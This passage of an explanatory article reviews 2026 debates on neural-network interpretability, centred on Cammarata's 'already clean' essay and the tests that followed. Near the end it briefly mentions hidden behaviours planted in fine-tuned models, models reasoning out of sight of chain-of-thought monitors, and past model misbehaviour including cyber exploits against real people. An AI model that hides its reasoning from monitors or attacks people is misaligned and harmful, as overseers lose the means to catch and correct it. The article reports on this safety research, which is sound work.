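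HLTH (2026) reported on a small medical test, run in March 2026, in which 13 models answered a question about a patient's cough that depended on the order of events. Gemini was consistently right, Grok was right some of the time, and the other 11, including Kimi K2.5 Thinking and Llama 4 Maverick, failed every time. The test shows that fairly recent models could share a weakness, but one question is too little to tell how often they make medical mistakes in general.

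Grok's results also bear on the proposed remedies. It answered by having several internal agents debate the case. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* reports that Grok failed when none of the agents concentrated on the timeline, however much they argued, and did better when one of them did so early enough. In 40 runs, it never succeeded when the debate lasted less than 25 seconds. The agents needed both time and one agent checking the right thing, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows in advance what to check.

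In July 2026, Quanta Magazine called the science of whether AI reasons "far from settled". The following month, in the magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed why AI doesn't reason as people do and how researchers could measure it better. The disagreement is partly over what "reasoning" means. A model may be reliable or wrong whether or not it reasons like a person.

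Faulty reasoning matters more when nobody can check the result. Mathematicians can go through a proof line by line, however the model found it, but a patient given a diagnosis has to rely on the process that produced it. Even a full record of an AI discussion contains only what the agents wrote, which may not match the computation inside the network.

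## The claim that neural networks are easier to understand than was thought

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings rather than relying on what the model writes about itself. In October 2026, Gent covered a much-discussed essay in this field for SingularityHub. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers had mistaken an ordinary kind of order for disorder, and that people can study most of a network's parts directly.

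Cammarata had helped to establish the opposite view while working at OpenAI. He calls his 26,000-word essay "a working hypothesis", but some of the coverage was more excited. Futurism's headline for Landymore (2026) was *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. By contrast, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *AI's black box may not be so black after all* that South African experts considered the findings unverified.

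Cammarata put one of his networks online for readers to browse, and anyone can download the language model behind his best-known figure. But Goodfire's technical paper didn't appear until 10 November, and other researchers' tests came after that, so in October a journalist had only the essay and the first reactions to work from.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A neuron in a network combines numbers from earlier layers into a single number, its activation, and passes it on. To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run many pictures or passages of text through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated functions.

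The leading explanation was superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adding the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −1/2 for B and C, and the network can treat negative results as zero. If B and C are present together, the result for each is only 1/2, so the arrangement works well only when concepts rarely occur together. Neither neuron stands for a single concept, and the first helps represent all three.

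If real networks work this way, labelling neurons one at a time is hopeless. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping patterns, and studied that model instead of the original network. Early results for language models seemed to justify using a second model. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of a small model's neurons on a 14-point scale, and the median score was 0. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

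### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Cammarata now thinks that the famous neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report. If so, the neuron responded to a single feature all along, and researchers had given it the wrong label. People can find some resemblance between almost any two sets of pictures, so a stricter test of the new label is whether the neuron also responds to V shapes on objects that are neither cats nor cars.

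The broader evidence comes from a version of InceptionV1 that Cammarata retrained with improvements engineers had since developed to help deep networks learn. The size and training data stayed the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a network with fewer neurons should mix more unrelated things together. The small networks instead had broader categories, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, if other people agree on which neurons are easy to interpret.

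Cammarata also withdrew an example of his own. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a car detector appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. *Zoom In*, their 2020 paper with colleagues at OpenAI, presented this as superposition. If the network were storing "car" among the dog neurons, later neurons should recover it, but Cammarata now says none do. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

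He attributes most of the remaining odd mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up related meanings as training continues. One neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last would probably think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

### What the 90% estimate counts

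Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates in the essay that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative.

Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B compute their activation *a* as

*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

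where *g* and *u* are two different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. The SiLU function leaves large positive values of *g* almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero, so *g* acts as a gate. Since *u* can have either sign, so can *a*. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed list of numbers, *w*, to the data that later layers read. A positive activation therefore pushes the model's output one way, and a negative activation pushes it the opposite way.

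Suppose a neuron has strong positive activations on recipes and strong negative ones on tax law. It has two unrelated jobs, but only one at each pole. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how often the remaining poles belong to the same neurons. Many of those neurons could still have two jobs in total. Counting poles separately is reasonable, because anyone studying the network can see the sign and the two signs have opposite effects. But a summary that said 90% of neurons have one job would overstate Cammarata's estimate.

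The figure also depends on how the researcher treats weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this, and also that the percentage depends on what counts as "one thing". He says he kept a number in the essay because early reviewers wanted a rough guide. The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% doesn't measure progress, since the two projects used different models, tools and definitions.

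### The first objections

According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The hunch criticism is partly fair, since the figures for language models came from preliminary audits and Cammarata himself offered a hypothesis. But the retraining of InceptionV1 was more than a hunch, because others could repeat the experiment.

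Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. There is no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so the percentage is best read as "almost nothing".

Hilton and Cammarata could both be right. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so more than a trillion pairs of neurons in different layers might affect each other. Labeling every neuron correctly would still leave most of those interactions unexplained. Cammarata says he mostly understands the improved InceptionV1, but his claim about language models is narrower and concerns most of their neurons.

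Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputed the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). His team had already moved away from the ambitious reverse-engineering that Cammarata wanted to revive. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Nanda and seven colleagues, describes their shift to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. By that standard, readable neurons are valuable only if they help someone detect or correct a fault.

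### Tests in November

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), answered part of Potts's objection. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neuron groups, or "experts", for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, the model's average loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depended mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

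The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested, then checked whether the descriptions predicted anything. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is the weaker result, because telling a passage about Colorado from a random one is fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were just labels invented after the fact to connect unrelated examples.

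The paper makes a weaker claim than the essay's title. It accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and claims only that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions. Cammarata is one of its five authors, all from Goodfire, so the paper isn't an independent check.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, responds to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

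They also found that facts are spread across many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, although most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from tests on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in its penalty within the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, well above the 7.8% in Goodfire's experiment. Although the share fell as models grew, the number of neurons needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Each neuron might still be easy to read, but an explanation of any one prediction would have to include far more of them.

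### From neurons to behaviour

A description of a neuron covers what activates it, or at best what it adds to the output. To predict behaviour, researchers also need to know how the rest of the network will use that contribution in a new situation. For example, finding a neuron that detects a user's false belief wouldn't tell them whether the model will acknowledge the belief or correct it, the choice many models got wrong in the KaBLE tests.

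testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related criticism of Goodfire's work. Researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly to explain harmful behaviour and anticipate it before it occurred, including in models that nobody had built yet. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that lead to such behaviour.

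Neurons have nevertheless proved useful for some practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models. These results count against Potts's second point, that the underlying problems are no easier.

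In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's main interpretability team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months.

One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes a chain of thought less useful for catching misbehaviour. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring of models' internal activations. Another reason is the need to investigate past misbehaviour, such as cyber exploits aimed at real people and systems. Those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which a list of neuron labels wouldn't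 reveal by itself.

### Explaining networks from the outside in 2017

Gent had written about a version of this problem nine years earlier, in a September 2017 article on explaining the outputs of language-processing networks. That month, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a way to do this without looking inside the network.

The method takes a sentence, generates many slightly different versions of it and feeds them to the network. It uses statistics to estimate which words in the input affect which words in the output. If changing "dog" to "cat" in an English sentence changes "chien" to "chat" in the French translation and little else, the method links "dog" to "chien". It gathers the strongest links into groups, which serve as the explanation.

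Such an explanation covers one output, which is often what a user wants to know about. It can also expose a fault, such as a translation that depends on a word that should be irrelevant. But it doesn't show how the network got from one word to the other, and we can learn little from it about sentences unlike the ones tested.

By October 2026, Gent was covering the opposite approach, which starts with a network's parts and tries to work up to its behaviour. The systems had also changed, from translation programs with one narrow task to LLMs that can write code, discuss a diagnosis or act as agents, so there was far more behaviour to explain. The older method still has a practical advantage because it needs only a system's inputs and outputs. Outsiders can use it on a commercial model whose developer keeps the parameters secret, even though they can't examine that model's neurons.
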